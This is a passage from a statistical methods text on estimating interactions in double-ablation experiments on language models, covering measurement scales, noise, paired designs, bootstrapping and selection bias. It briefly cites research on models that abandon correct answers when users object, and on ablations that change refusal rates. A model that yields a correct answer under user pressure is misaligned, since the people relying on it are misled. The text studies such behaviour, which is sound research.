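*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) restates the condition as a comparison of three quantities, which for a double ablation are the effect of A averaged over the cases with and without B, the effect of B averaged over the cases with and without A, and half of I. The quantity with the smallest absolute value can vanish on another scale. In the example above, the average effects are 0.9 and 1.1 and half of I is 0.4, so a change of scale can remove the interaction.

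A complete shared path lies on the boundary, because ablating A has no effect once B is ablated. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline, since they depend on an effect being exactly zero, and a nonsignificant result does not establish that. An idle backup has the same problem. If ablating it moves the right token's probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, the effect on probability looks like zero, but the logit difference falls by 2.3.

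Nonremovable interactions seem rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as nonremovable. They also gave 100 students and academics a questionnaire with invented results, and only four recognised the removable interaction as removable.

When outputs are averaged over prompts, even an interaction classed as nonremovable may disappear on another scale. Suppose one condition gives logit differences of 3 and 3 on two prompts, and another gives 0 and 8. The second has the higher average logit difference (4 against 3) but the lower average probability (0.75 against 0.95). Converting each prompt's logit difference to a probability before averaging can therefore change the order of the four average outputs, so researchers need to recompute the interaction on the new scale instead of relying on the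 order of the original averages.

An interaction can appear even when the output measure is perfect. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who train two, three, four or five times a week depending on two incentives, whose effects on training add up. Their times over 5 km are 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes, respectively. Minutes measure speed accurately, but the incentives still interact in their effect on speed, because each extra training session reduces the time by less. Nonlinear steps inside a transformer, such as normalisation, can also make additive effects interact before the logits are computed.

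### How geneticists choose a null model

Every test for an interaction needs a null model, a rule that predicts the combined effect of two unrelated changes. Mani and colleagues trace the additive, product and logarithmic rules of genetics to a single rule, multiplication, applied to three measures of fitness. If a mutant's growth rate is W times that of the normal strain, its population grows by a factor of 2^W in the time the normal strain takes to double.

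| What multiplies | Expected growth rate of the double mutant |
|---|---|
| Growth rate, W | Wx × Wy |
| Population relative to normal, 2^(W − 1) | Wx + Wy − 1 |
| New cells per original cell, 2^W − 1 | log₂[(2^Wx − 1)(2^Wy − 1) + 1] |

The minimum rule assumes that the slowest process determines the overall rate, so the milder mutation has no effect once the other is present. No change of scale makes these effects additive. Under this rule, a result that looks like a completely shared path counts as no interaction.

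The choice of rule has affected substantive conclusions. Biologists study the average interaction between harmful mutations partly because it bears on why sexual reproduction evolved. After excluding mutations with extreme effects, Mani and colleagues found a significantly positive average under the additive rule (0.027) but not under the logarithmic one (0.016). When both single mutants kept at least 90% of normal fitness, the researchers could not distinguish the rules statistically. *Genetic landscape of T cells identifies synthetic lethality for T-ALL* likewise reports no material difference between the four rules.

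Most gene pairs should not interact, so geneticists can judge a rule for predicting double-mutant fitness by how well it fits the typical pair. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, applied this test to a dataset built from more than 20 million yeast strains. For pairs whose fitter single mutant had 72% of normal fitness, the product rule had a median error of −0.8%. The additive rule predicted too little growth, with an error of 9.8%, and the minimum rule predicted too much, with an error of −16.8%. The researchers also found that the product rule arises approximately in two mathematical models of cell growth, which gives it some support beyond its fit to the data.

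A researcher could calibrate a scale for a language model in the same way, by looking for one on which most pairs are additive. But the components of a transformer all share one residual stream, so it is less safe to assume that most pairs are unrelated. Random pairs also tend to have small effects, so they are a poor guide to the right scale for large effects. The best scale may not carry over to another task, either. Calzone and colleagues picked the rule whose predictions correlated best with their simulated double mutants, and found that the best rule could change with the network, the output and the starting conditions. The calibration should use different pairs from those under study, because fitting the scale to the same pairs may hide the interaction being measured.

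### Logit difference, log probability and probability

The table below uses the same additive pair as before, in which each ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.5. The last row gives the interaction in KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. The derivation of this interaction comes later in the section.

| Measure | I, starting from 3 | I, starting from 1.5 | I, starting from 0 |
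|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log probability of the right token | +0.34 | +0.52 | +0.34 |
| Probability of the right token | +0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |
| KL divergence from the intact output | +0.34 | +0.52 | +0.34 |

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. The head adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model does, but its effect on probability depends on the baseline. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

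The logit difference can also mislead, because an ablation that damages the model indiscriminately pushes its predictions towards uniform and the logit difference towards zero. For example, ablating one site might reduce the logit difference from 3 to 0.2, ablating another might reduce it to 0.1, and ablating both might reduce it to 0. Then I is −2.7, which looks like a shared path even if the sites are unrelated. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the individual answers, which can show whether a patch helped one answer or only harmed the other.

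Log probability closely follows the logit difference while the right token is unlikely, but levels off once that token becomes the top guess. With two competing tokens, the curve bends in only one direction, and Loftus showed that such curves allow some conclusions. If each ablation does harm with or without the other, a pair that is additive or subadditive in log probability must be subadditive in logits, because the bend can only push I upwards. A superadditive result in log probability is ambiguous, since a pair that is additive in logits also produces one.

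With a full vocabulary, these measures also capture different effects. An ablation that makes the model favour "the" over any name lowers the probability of "Mary" but may leave the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. Two sites could therefore interact in their effect on whether a name comes next but have additive effects on which name it is.

Probability can also hide components altogether. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched clean activity into corrupted IOI runs in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping names, the logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative name movers, but probability detected only one. A floor effect would explain this, because the correct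 name is already unlikely in a corrupted run and a head that works against it can hardly lower its probability further.

### Accuracy and judged behaviour

Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer beats the wrong one, so on a single prompt it can make additive effects look like a logic gate. When each ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.5, as before, the result depends on the starting value. If the difference starts at 2, the answer stays right after either ablation alone but becomes wrong after both, so I = +1, as in an OR circuit. If it starts at 1, either ablation alone makes the answer wrong, so I = −1, as in an AND circuit. If it starts at 4, the answer stays right even after both ablations, and both sites look irrelevant.

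Averaging accuracy over many prompts smooths out its steps but can still distort the interaction. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. If the differences were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 1.45. If two ablations each lowered every difference by 1, and together lowered it by 2, accuracy would fall by about 3.2 percentage points under either ablation alone and 13.4 under both. The joint loss is more than twice the sum of the separate losses, even though the effects on the logit difference are exactly additive. Loftus points out that knowing a curve is S-shaped, like this one, makes interactions no safer to interpret than knowing only that it rises.

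Chance performance puts an upper limit on I that researchers can calculate in advance. Suppose a model scores 90% on four-option questions, and its score falls to 45% when A alone is ablated and to 40% when B alone is ablated. The single effects add up to 95 points, but the score can fall only 65 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. Unless the joint ablation makes the model worse than chance, I can be at most 65 − 95 = −30 points, however A and B are connected.

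For open-ended behaviour such as refusing a request, researchers often have a person or another model judge each response and report the percentage that show the behaviour. This rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests normally and 90% after either ablation alone. The joint rate would be 82% if the effects add up in percentage points, but about 62% if they add up in the log odds of refusal. The effects are superadditive on both scales only if the joint rate is below 62%.

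On a scale from 1 to 5, the step from 1 to 2 also may not represent the same change as the step from 4 to 5. Garcia-Marques and colleagues mention people who avoid the ends of a rating scale and so report milder feelings than they have. A judge with that habit would compress large effects, so two ablations with additive effects could appear to overlap.

### KL divergence and unsigned effects

KL divergence compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's across the whole vocabulary. It is zero for the intact model and rises with any change, helpful or harmful. Let p be the intact probabilities and v the change in each token's logit. The ablated probabilities are proportional to p × e^v, and

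KL = ln Σ p e^v − Σ p v

For small v, replacing e^v with 1 + v + v²/2 and keeping terms up to the second order gives

KL ≈ ½ [Σ p v² − (Σ p v)²] = ½ Var(v)

where the variance weights each token by its intact probability. KL is therefore quadratic, so doubling a small change in the logits roughly quadruples it. If two ablations change the logits by a and b, and by a + b together, then

I ≈ ½ Var(a + b) − ½ Var(a) − ½ Var(b) = Cov(a, b)

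Although the two logit changes are exactly additive, the interaction in KL is their covariance. It is positive when the ablations push the predictions in the same direction and negative when they push them in opposite directions.

KL divergence can show an interaction between two ablations whose effects on the logits are additive. If two tokens are equally likely, an ablation that shifts their logit difference by 0.4 produces a KL of 0.020. A second ablation that shifts it by another 0.4 in the same direction raises the KL to 0.078, about twice the sum of the two separate effects. If the second ablation instead shifts the difference by 0.4 in the opposite direction, the joint KL is zero. Measured by KL, the first pair looks as if one pathway backs up the other, while the second looks as if the pathways overlap.

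Other measures record the size of an effect without squaring it, such as the absolute change in a logit difference or the length of the vector of logit changes. For these, the triangle inequality gives

|a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|

so additive effects can look additive or subadditive but never superadditive. An ablation that raises the logit difference by 0.5 and one that lowers it by 0.3 have sizes of 0.5 and 0.3. Together they raise it by 0.2, and I in absolute size is −0.6. The next table compares the two kinds of measure for small additive changes of equal size, taking length as the square root of the variance above.

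| Directions of the two logit changes | Joint KL ÷ sum | Joint length ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 | 1 |
| Unrelated (zero covariance) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0 |

A superadditive result is therefore evidence that the logit effects aren't additive if the measure is length, but not if it is KL. A subadditive result is ambiguous under either measure. The middle row is probably the easiest to misread, because a reader could take a ratio of 0.71 to mean that almost a third of the two sites' effects overlap, when they may not overlap at all.

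Unsigned measures can also hide a reversal. The effect of head 11.2 changed by 0.60 when it switched from harmful to helpful, but its absolute size fell by 0.12, from 0.36 to 0.24.

The researcher can avoid this problem by calculating the interaction for each token's logit before measuring the size of the resulting vector. That size is zero if and only if the logit effects are additive. Gong and colleagues do something similar when they rank heads by how much their effects grow. They apply the variance above separately to a head's effect before and after the name movers are removed, so a head whose effect stays the same scores exactly zero. Subtracting ordinary KL values, all measured from the intact model, would leave the covariance in the result.

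### Ratios of joint to summed effects

Dividing the joint effect by the sum of the single effects removes none of these distortions. For the additive pair in the first table, the ratio of probability effects is 1.68 when the logit difference starts at 3 and 0.71 when it starts at 0.

Ratios also fail when the single effects nearly cancel. Suppose ablating A reduces performance by 0.50 and ablating both A and B reduces it by 0.30, while B is a harmful component whose measured effect varies slightly.

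| Effect of B | Sum | I | Joint ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 3 |
| −0.48 | 0.02 | +0.28 | 15 |
| −0.55 | −0.05 | +0.35 | −6 |

The interaction changes by 0.15 from top to bottom, but the ratio jumps from 3 to 15 and then to −6. If s is the sum and J the joint effect, a small error e in s changes the ratio by about −eJ/s², so halving s makes the same error change the ratio four times as much. An average of ratios over many pairs can therefore depend mostly on the few pairs with the smallest sums. Dividing the total joint effect by the total of the sums is steadier, unless the total of the sums is also close to zero.

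### Choosing a scale before the experiment

Logits are easiest to justify for studying how components work together. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this kind of research, partly because it can detect components that harm performance. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, since that takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

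But the behaviour of interest may itself be a probability. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company that tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for remote workers in log odds (1.46 against 0.59) but larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should go by percentage points and mentor the on-site workers.

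The same holds for ablations meant to make a model safer. Suppose that removing either A or B alone lowers the rate of harmful replies from 10% to 4%, and removing both lowers it to 1.5%. The effects are almost exactly additive in log odds, but they are subadditive in the number of harmful replies prevented, because the first removal prevents 6 per 100 replies and the second only 2.5 more. That subadditivity matters when deciding whether the second removal is worthwhile, since the decision depends on how many more harmful replies it prevents.

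The researcher should write down the claim and its scale before the joint run. The scale should be the logit difference for a claim about how two components combine, and the rate for a claim about how often something happens. The report should also give the interaction on a second scale, chosen at the same time and curved differently from the first. It should include all four outputs on both scales. Log probability and KL are a poor pair because they give identical interactions whenever the logits are additive. If the sign changes between scales, the experiment supports a claim about the chosen measure but not about how the components are connected.

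Wagenmakers and colleagues also suggest checking whether an interaction holds at high, medium and low levels of performance. For a language model, this means grouping prompts by the intact model's logit difference. If the effects of ablating two sites are additive in logits, their interaction in probability should fall from positive to negative as the prompts get harder, while their interaction in logits stays near zero in every group.

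## Sampling noise in interaction estimates

Even on a well-chosen scale, I is an estimate, because the four outputs are averages over a limited set of prompts. Another set would give a different value. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between repetitions of the same experiment. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and researchers call a result significant if this interval excludes zero. Even when the data clearly establish both single effects, the interval for their interaction often includes zero.

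### Why I is noisier than a single effect

A trial is one prompt, run once in one of the four conditions and scored. Suppose each condition has n trials of its own, and scores within a condition have variance s². The average score in each condition then has variance s²/n. The variances of independent quantities add whether we add or subtract the quantities, which gives the following results.

| Quantity | Formula | Variance |
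|---|---|---|
| Effect of A, averaged over B intact and B ablated | ½[(Y0 − YA) + (YB − YAB)] | s²/n |
| Single effect of A | Y0 − YA | 2s²/n |
| Joint effect | Y0 − YAB | 2s²/n |
| Interaction, I | YA + YB − YAB − Y0 | 4s²/n |
| Sum of the single effects | 2Y0 − YA − YB | 6s²/n |

The standard error of I is therefore √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single effect. The sum of the single effects is even noisier than I, because it counts the error in Y0 twice. Half of that error cancels when we subtract the sum from the joint effect. Combining the published error bars for the joint effect and the sum as if they were independent gives I a variance of 8s²/n, twice the correct value.

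Extra intact runs help only a little. Even a perfectly accurate Y0 would lower the variance of I only from 4s²/n to 3s²/n.

### The factor of 16

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He compares the interaction with a main effect, which is the effect of one factor averaged over both levels of the other (the first row of the table). The interaction has twice the standard error. If it is also half as large, its ratio of size to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many trials.

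Ablation studies usually compare the interaction I with the effect of one ablation in the intact model. This single effect is noisier than a main effect, so the standard error of I is only √2 times that of the single effect. An interaction half the size of the single effect therefore needs (√2 × 2)² = 8 times as many trials to reach the same ratio of effect to standard error. In general, if I is f times as large as the single effect, it needs 2/f² times as many trials.

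| Size of I relative to A's single effect | Example | Trials needed relative to the single effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A loses a quarter of its effect once B is gone | 32 times |
| 0.5 | A loses half of its effect | 8 times |
| 0.7 | A loses 70% of its effect | 4 times |
| 1 | Complete shared path | 2 times |
| 5.2 | Backup head 10.2 | 0.07 times |

The statistics blog Data Colada derived the figures for 0.7 and 1 for psychology experiments that test whether an effect shrinks or disappears under a new condition. If the first study had an 80% chance of finding the effect, a second study with groups of the same size has only a 51% chance of finding that it disappears. In one well-known pair of studies, the first had 31 people per group and the second had 21, but the second needed at least 62.

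The last row uses the name mover experiment described earlier, where the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A backup that does little in the intact model is easier to detect by its interaction than by its single effect. Partial overlap takes more samples to detect, because I is then smaller than either single effect.

Gelman's factor therefore depends on how large we expect the interaction to be. In a later explanation of the rule, he gives the example of a treatment with an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another, so the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. If the effects are 30 and 10, the interaction equals the main effect and the factor falls to 4. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the main effect, and estimating it takes no more data than estimating the main effect.

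*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, objects that interactions are as easy to detect as main effects of the same size. Its simulations support this, but they code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1. With that coding, equal coefficients mean that the interaction, measured as a difference between differences, is twice the main effect. This matches Gelman's example of 40 and 0, so the two accounts differ only in how they define equal effect sizes, not in their mathematics.

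### An example with behaviour rates

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 60% of trials when intact, 40% when only A or only B is ablated, and 30% when both are, with 100 trials per condition. For a rate p, the variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the first three conditions and 0.21 for the last.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A | 0.20 | √(0.48/100) = 0.069 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
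| Effect of B | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| I | −0.10 | √(0.93/100) = 0.096 | −0.29 to +0.09 |

Both single effects are significant, but the interval for the interaction I includes −0.20 (a complete shared path), zero (separate contributions) and small positive values (a weak backup).

Power is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. At the true rates above, detecting each single effect with that power takes about 94 trials per condition, while detecting the interaction I takes 2.8² × 0.93/0.10² ≈ 730. With 100 trials per condition, the power to detect I is about 18%.

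At such low power, the significant estimates are too large. With 100 trials, an estimate of I must be at least 0.19 in size to be significant, nearly double the true size of 0.10. Significant estimates in the right direction would average −0.24. In a typical one, each estimated single effect would be about 0.27 and the estimated joint effect about 0.30, so the path would look almost completely shared when the true overlap is only partial. In Gelman's example, with 10% power, the significant estimates average more than three times the true interaction.

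### Pairing the four conditions

The calculations so far used separate trials for each condition. In a paired design, the researcher runs all four conditions on the same n prompts and calculates the interaction, d, within each prompt. I is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. The invented logit differences below show how much pairing can reduce the standard error.

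| Prompt | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

The average of d is 0.20 and its standard error is 0.04. Treating the four columns as separate samples gives the same average but a standard error of 1.80, about 44 times larger.

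An easy prompt raises all four outputs, so that increase cancels in d. Differences in the single effects cancel too. Ablating A lowers the output by 0.8 on prompt 1 and by 0.3 on prompt 2, but the joint run for each prompt includes the same drop. If the two effects were additive on every prompt, d would always be zero, however much the prompts and the single effects varied. d therefore varies only when the interaction varies, which is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues could distinguish an average interaction of −0.004 from zero with 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts.

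If the scores in any two conditions have correlation ρ, the variance of I falls from 4s²/n to 4s²(1 − ρ)/n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the equivalent reduction for comparisons between two models "free". In MRC CBU's simulations with 40 subjects, pairing at a correlation of 0.5 raised the power to detect the interaction from about 35% to about 60%. Readers cannot work out the effect of this correlation from four averages with separate error bars, so a paper should report the standard error of d.

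Pairing does not always remove enough noise. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, tested whether two ways of saving computation in a robot-control model interact. The noise in their paired conditions had a correlation of 0.92, so most of it cancelled. But in a pilot with 16 starting states, the interaction was about 0.0045, smaller than the average noise of 0.0066 per state. They had decided beforehand to run the full experiment only if its expected confidence interval was narrow enough to distinguish the possible outcomes. It was not, so they stopped and called the result "inconclusive, not a null result". They estimate that a proper test would need several hundred to about 2,000 states.

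### Logits and sampled text

If the prompt and the replacement are fixed, the logit difference is the same in every run, apart from small numerical effects, so repeating a run adds no information. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) repeated three head-ablation experiments and got result files that were identical except for the timestamps.

Even if a model is deterministic, its results can vary with the choice of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two deterministic models answering 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each score would typically vary by about 5 on another 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

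If the model writes replies and a judge scores them, generation and judging add noise of their own.

| Source of noise | Logit difference | Sampled and judged text | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes | Yes | More distinct prompts |
| Choice of donor prompts | If the ablation uses random donors | If the ablation uses random donors | More donors, reused across conditions |
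| Generation | No | Yes | More replies or more prompts |
| Judge | No | Yes | Better or repeated judging |
| Training seed | For claims about more than one trained model | For claims about more than one trained model | Retrained models |

Donors can be paired as well as prompts. If A takes its replacement from the same donor in the single and joint runs, an unusually damaging donor affects both runs, and much of its influence cancels in the interaction estimate.

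For sampled text, let τ² be the variance of the true interaction between prompts and g² the generation variance summed over the four conditions. With n prompts and K replies per prompt in each condition, the variance of I is

(τ² + g²/K)/n

More replies per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. For a fixed total number of replies, the best design therefore uses as many distinct prompts as possible, with one reply each. Repeated replies are useful when good prompts are scarce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates a standard error of 6 percentage points for the difference between two typical models. Pairing lowers it to 4 points, and pairing combined with averaging many replies lowers it to 1 or 2.

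Wang also finds that scores on many benchmarks roughly fit a model in which half of the variance comes from generation. If that were true in the behaviour-rate example, and pairing removed the other half, I would need about 365 prompts instead of 730. Logits avoid generation noise, and Miller recommends using next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers where the task allows it.

Errors by the judge can also shrink the estimated interaction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects, and used another language model as the judge. The judge agreed with a human on 81% of 200 episodes. Suppose a judge wrongly reports the behaviour in 10% of the trials without it and misses it in 10% of the trials with it. Every difference between rates then shrinks by a fifth.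 In the example, I becomes −0.08, and the number of trials needed for 80% power rises from 730 to about 1,170. If the error rate differs between conditions, perhaps because damaged text is harder to judge, the errors can create a false interaction that more trials will not remove.

Numerical precision can also affect sampled text. Aamir and Bin Adil found that lowering it changed about one label in ten, which is enough to outweigh a small effect if the conditions use different precisions.

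Training seeds matter when a claim is about a kind of model rather than one set of weights. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating a chosen head did 3.2 times as much damage as ablating a control head. When the researchers retrained the system with five different seeds, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, with the first result the largest of the five.

### What to resample

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the data as if they were the whole population. For a double ablation, the researcher draws n prompts from the original n with replacement, keeps the four outputs for each prompt together, and recalculates I. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. For a plain average of d, the formula above gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios and for prompts that come in groups.

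A bootstrap should resample whatever the claim generalises over, which is usually the prompt. An experiment with 20 prompts and 50 replies to each has 20 independent units, not 1,000. Resampling the 1,000 replies individually treats them as independent and gives an interval that is too narrow if the interaction varies between prompts. Li and colleagues apply this principle when they ablate groups of heads on prompts with repeated symbols. Three of their four symbol orders use the same fixed prompts in every trial, so they report an interval for new prompts only for the random order, where the prompts differ between trials.

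Prompts that share a question or a template are not fully independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for such groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies how models learn to avoid a repeated name, first resamples sentence templates and then the items within each one. The same approach suits IOI prompts, although 15 templates is a small sample for estimating how much templates differ.

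A bootstrap cannot measure variation that is absent from the data. In earlier work, Aamir and Bin Adil tested emotional and plain objections on Llama-3.2-1B, using one sentence for each kind, and found a large difference between them (odds ratio 4.0). The difference disappeared when they used five wordings of each kind. Resampling the questions in the first experiment could not have revealed this, because each kind of objection had the same wording in every question.

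### Choosing sites by their effects

Researchers often pick the two sites with the largest measured effects and then reuse those measurements to calculate I. The largest measurements tend to be inflated by noise, so the sum of the single effects is too high. The joint run was not used to choose the sites, so its error averages zero. I is therefore too low, and a truly additive pair looks subadditive.

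Suppose that none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects a behaviour with a rate of 0.60, and that each head is ablated in 100 trials. Even if the researcher knows the intact rate exactly, the two heads with the largest measured effects will appear to lower it by about 0.13 and 0.11. Ablating both in new trials will have no effect on average, so the expected value of I is about −0.24, which looks like strong overlap between the two heads.

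Pairing limits this bias. If all four outputs are logits on the same prompts, a set of prompts that exaggerates A's effect in the single run also exaggerates it in the joint run, so an additive pair still has an interaction of zero. The bias appears when the single and joint runs use different prompts, donors or separately sampled text.

The safest remedy is to choose the sites on one set of prompts and measure all four outputs on another. *Copying Before Suppression* selects heads on one set, ranks them on a second and reports their effects on a third. Li and colleagues derive a condition under which the ranking can be trusted, for scores based on what each head writes directly to the output. For 144 heads and 95% confidence, their formula requires a gap of about 8.3 standard errors between the last head chosen and the first left out. This worst-case requirement is conservative, but it shows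 why heads near the cut-off often change places.

Huang's experiment shows how a single effect can survive this check while a difference between effects does not. Huang gave GPT-2 small four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and measured them on another 100. Ablating one of them lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads chosen at random. To test whether the five heads were specific to copying, Huang then subtracted their effect on arithmetic problems. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of five heads had a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056 and the share rose to 27%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference stood out from the random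 sets. Huang compared two tasks rather than two sites, but an interaction estimate also subtracts one effect from another.

### One baseline for many pairs

Researchers who study many pairs usually measure the intact model once and use the result for every pair. If that measurement is too high by 0.05, every I is too low by 0.05. If the trials in the other conditions are independent, the errors in I have a correlation of 0.25 for two pairs with no site in common. The correlation is 0.5 for two pairs that share a site, because they also share a single-ablation run.

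A table in which 14 of 15 pairs are subadditive is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over pairs does not solve the problem, because the standard error of the average cannot fall below that of the baseline, which is 0.049 in the example with behaviour rates, however many pairs there are. More intact runs are worthwhile when averaging, although they help a single pair very little. A bootstrap should apply the same resampled prompts to every pair so that its results include the shared error.

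A difference in software can have the same effect. Aamir and Bin Adil needed special code to ablate activity while a model wrote its replies. With Llama-3.1-8B, 13% of the replies from this code fell into repetitive loops even with nothing ablated, compared with under 1% from the standard code. They therefore used the special code for the intact runs too. Otherwise, the difference between the programs would have counted as an effect of the ablation. In a double ablation, this error would lower every I by the same amount.

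### Testing for additivity

A nonsignificant interaction does not show that two effects are additive, because the interval may also include the value expected if the two effects share a path completely, as it does in the example with behaviour rates. A common mistake is to compare the significance of two effects instead of their sizes. Ablating A lowers the rate by a significant 0.20 in the intact model and by a nonsignificant 0.10 (standard error 0.067) once B is ablated. This does not establish that ablating B changes A's effect, because the test of that claim is I, which is also not significant.

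Aamir and Bin Adil's ablation results show the difference between an informative null result and an uninformative one. In each of three models, they removed a direction in the activations meant to represent giving in to the user.

| Model | Change in rate of abandoning a right answer for a wrong one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
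| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |

The Llama interval excludes a fall of 4.8 points, which is evidence against an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of that size. The two Qwen effects differ by only 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, although the paper treats the smaller model as a negative control in which the ablation does nothing.

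An equivalence test checks whether an interaction is small enough to ignore. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses δ, the largest interaction that would not matter. If the 90% confidence interval for I lies entirely between −δ and +δ, the effects are additive for practical purposes. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The test can require many trials. For example, if each single-ablation rate is 0.40, the joint rate is 0.20, and the effects are truly additive, an 80% chance of showing that I is within 0.05 of zero takes about 3,000 independent trials per condition.

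The limit has to use the same definition of the interaction as the estimate. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with different combinations of five design changes and set a practical limit of 0.02 on interactions in the loss. The largest average interaction was 0.0122, or about 0.017 after adding a margin for noise, which is within the limit. But the study's averaging halves the interaction. According to the paper, 0.012 means that one change alters the benefit of another by about 0.024, provided that interactions among three or more changes are negligible. A limit of 0.02 on its measure therefore corresponds to a limit of 0.04 on I.

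### Surrogate data without an interaction

Some summaries of interactions, such as the mean absolute value of I over many pairs, are positive even when every pair is additive. If each I has a standard error of 0.096, noise alone makes this mean about 0.08. Researchers can measure this effect of noise with additive surrogates, which are artificial data with realistic noise but an expected interaction of zero.

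For logits, the researcher adds the estimated I to every joint output, which makes the average of d zero and leaves its spread unchanged. Resampling prompts from the altered data shows what values the chosen summary takes for an additive pair. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researcher draws the joint trials at the additive rate, 0.20 in the example. The surrogates are additive only on the scale used to build them, so they cannot be used to determine which scale is right.

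Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, studied how models keep track of two things at once. Their documents switched between English and German on one schedule and between two topics on another. They averaged each model's internal activity for nine combinations of time since the last language switch and time since the last topic switch, then measured how much of the variation between the nine averages was an interaction between the two times. The estimate averaged 10.1% across ten models, but exactly additive surrogates, which have no interaction, still gave 5.2%. About half of the apparent interaction could therefore be noise.

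The floor also affects comparisons between models. Pythia-1.4B had the largest interaction, at 16.8%, but also the highest floor, at 11.2%. Subtracting the floor is only a rough correction, but it leaves 5.6 points for Pythia and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, which had looked more additive.

Surrogates also help when a researcher searches all pairs for interactions. Even if all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small were additive, about 515 would be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the largest observed I with the largest I in each surrogate dataset corrects for the size of the search. It also accounts for the errors that pairs share, if each surrogate uses the same resampled prompts for every pair.

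### How stable circuits are

Uncertainty about which sites belong to a circuit adds to the uncertainty in I. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect, so averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the effect. But most methods for finding circuits save time by estimating effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their average. The methods then keep only the connections that pass a threshold, so small errors determine which of the weaker ones are included in the circuit.

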